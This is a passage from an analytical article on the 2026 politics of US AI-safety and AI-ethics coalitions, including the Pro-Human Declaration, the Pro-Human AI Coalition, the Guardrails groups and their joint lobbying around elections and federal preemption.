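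The guests at the meeting had relevant expertise. The institute's page for it has biographies of staff from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, TechEquity and the conservative Heritage Foundation. A guest from Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, wrote there that the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety were "counterproductive for both sides".

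Partners can fill the gap when they address their own supporters. The campaign group Ekō is seeking a million signatures for the declaration. It says on its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, that AI is being used "to spy on our every waking moment". Someone who signs for that reason will get principles on data and privacy but none on state surveillance. Parents and artists in New York had similar misunderstandings about the RAISE Act.

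The Future of Life Institute has backed a demand about discrimination elsewhere. In spring 2026, labour organisations wrote to Congress about AI at work, including the risk of discrimination. The institute and Oxfam America added their names after the letter was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Signing late takes little effort, but it means a safety group has supported a demand that its own declaration omits.

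### Who runs the Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate body with a similar name. It announced itself on 15 September 2026 in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and executive director, Lara Galinsky, co-founded it with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Max Henderson of Ergo Impact.

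Those three organisations sit on the five-member steering committee with Omidyar Network and the Montreal research institute Mila. No union, church, parents' group, conservative organisation or research institute from the ethics camp has a seat. The wider membership includes the Atlantic Council, Aspen Digital, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group is more a network of think tanks and funders than the alliance of Bannon and the teachers' union that its name might suggest.

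Its programme is also different. Besides coordinating policy and testing messages, the members want to design alternative AI systems, create demand for them, and help countries other than the United States and China work together. An ethics group could join that work without campaigning on extinction risk.

It is less clear who pays for the coalition, or whether ordinary members vote on its positions. Omidyar Network has a seat on the committee and funds other organisations, but that doesn't show that it funds the coalition. A small group would want to know both things before lending its name.

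### What the speakers in Washington wanted

On the day the coalition launched, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Axios listed Sanders, Bannon, Alex Bores, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and the progressive congressman Greg Casar among the speakers, along with the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the head of the National Association of Evangelicals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, was also due to speak.

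The speakers shared the declaration's general aim of keeping AI under human control, but they did not call for a common bill in their published statements. Bannon accused "the Oligarchs" of lying about the dangers of acceleration without guardrails. Weingarten wanted elected officials to treat safety as at least as important as innovation, and hoped Democrats in particular would say so. Sanders posted a message that day telling AI executives to stop funding super PACs against candidates who favour serious rules.

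Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, came closest to making the kind of promise an alliance needs. She wanted Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI, but said that parents like her would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. If enough parents' groups held to this, legislators couldn't use child protection to keep them quiet about everything else.

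The partners still make their own arrangements with companies. Weingarten's union had agreed with Microsoft on a standard that keeps students' data out of AI training. The agreement fits the declaration's principle on data, but Microsoft was one of the companies the institute had kept out of New Orleans.

### Pressure from the left alone

As a charity, the Future of Life Institute can't endorse candidates, but it put up to $8 million into advertisements in five states. Candidates worried more about the industry's super PACs. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* describes a September report that advisers were privately urging Democrats in close races to avoid AI regulation, for fear of heavy spending against them.

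On 7 October, Guardrails Action warned in a letter from progressive groups that politicians who didn't commit to safety regulations would face "active, mobilized opposition" (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, a similarly named super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, began a push against industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

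The web page *Who we are* describes Guardrails Alliance as a "big tent" of union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives who have fought corporate power. Unlike the declaration, the page mentions civil rights, but it doesn't mention conservatives. An alliance like this can campaign against discriminatory software without considering whether Bannon's listeners would object, but it has less to offer a Republican senator whose vote it may need.

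### Objections and replies

Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute of "doomerism" that will slow innovation and help China, according to AFP. Tegmark replied that the declaration recognises AI's "incredible opportunities" and offers a better path to them. His reply addresses the charge of hostility to technology but not the one about China, because none of the 33 principles explains how to stop another country from building superintelligence first. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's work with other countries might help, though it deliberately excludes China.

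A critic could also doubt that 90 invited guests represent the public, but Javorsky points to polling. In one survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI. Almost as many, 69%, supported the safety camp's most drastic demand, prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. But the numbers come from the campaign itself, and people who agree with a principle may change their minds when they hear what it would require them to give up.

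The declaration attaches 32 other principles to its clause on superintelligence, yet its endorsers include PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign against the race to build superintelligence. The obvious objection from the safety side to such a long list is Yudkowsky and Soares's, that every extra demand drives someone away. But the two groups endorsed only the spirit of the text, so they can keep campaigning for their own demand and the other principles constrain them little. For the same reason, they have little claim on their partners' help.

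DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society aren't among the supporters the institute named in its announcement. Their earlier arguments suggest they might object to the text because it treats superintelligence as something companies could build. They might also object to its demand that nobody design AI systems "such that they deserve personhood", which assumes that a machine could deserve it. But Gebru could have written the rule that AI should not claim experiences it lacks.

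DAIR and Data & Society had signed a separate joint statement in July 2025, published by the AI Now Institute. Economic Security Project and Ekō signed that statement and also endorsed the declaration. If the two networks want to work together, these two groups could act as go-betweens, as some groups did after the antiwar coalition broke up.

### What the partners have done together

ARI's Senate letter of 16 September, sent the day after the assembly, is the best example of joint lobbying. Its signatories include the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, which had all supported the declaration. But no union or religious body signed it. They may not have been asked, or they may have been less willing to endorse a letter about frontier models than a general statement about humanity.

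In June, Demand Progress brought together a different mix of partners, gathering more than 130 groups to oppose the Great American AI Act and its limits on state laws. The service workers' union SEIU and Public Citizen signed, and the list published by Check My Ads includes Data & Society and Guardrails Action. The goal of blocking a bill gave Data & Society, an ethics research institute, a reason to join without endorsing any theory of AI catastrophe.

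Two days after the November elections, more than 50 groups asked the Democratic leaders in Congress to choose committee chairs who support binding rules, oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws, and refuse money from industry-backed political committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Civil rights organisations signed, and Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode helped lead the effort. The condition on money is awkward for Americans for Responsible Innovation, because its head co-founded the Anthropic-backed Public First Action. Applied strictly, it would rule out some of the politicians Public First Action supported.

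The institute, acting alone, achieved the clearest policy result on the right. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. He was using a safety organisation's help to address a present harm, though he did so without passing a law.

The only clear break was at Humans First, which split along party lines within weeks of its launch. None of the declaration's prominent signatories seems to have withdrawn, but they have had little reason to. A more serious test would be a bill that protected children from chatbots but overrode all other state AI laws. Parents' groups would then have to decide whether to follow Garcia, and the unions and safety groups would learn whether the declaration had earned them any loyalty.
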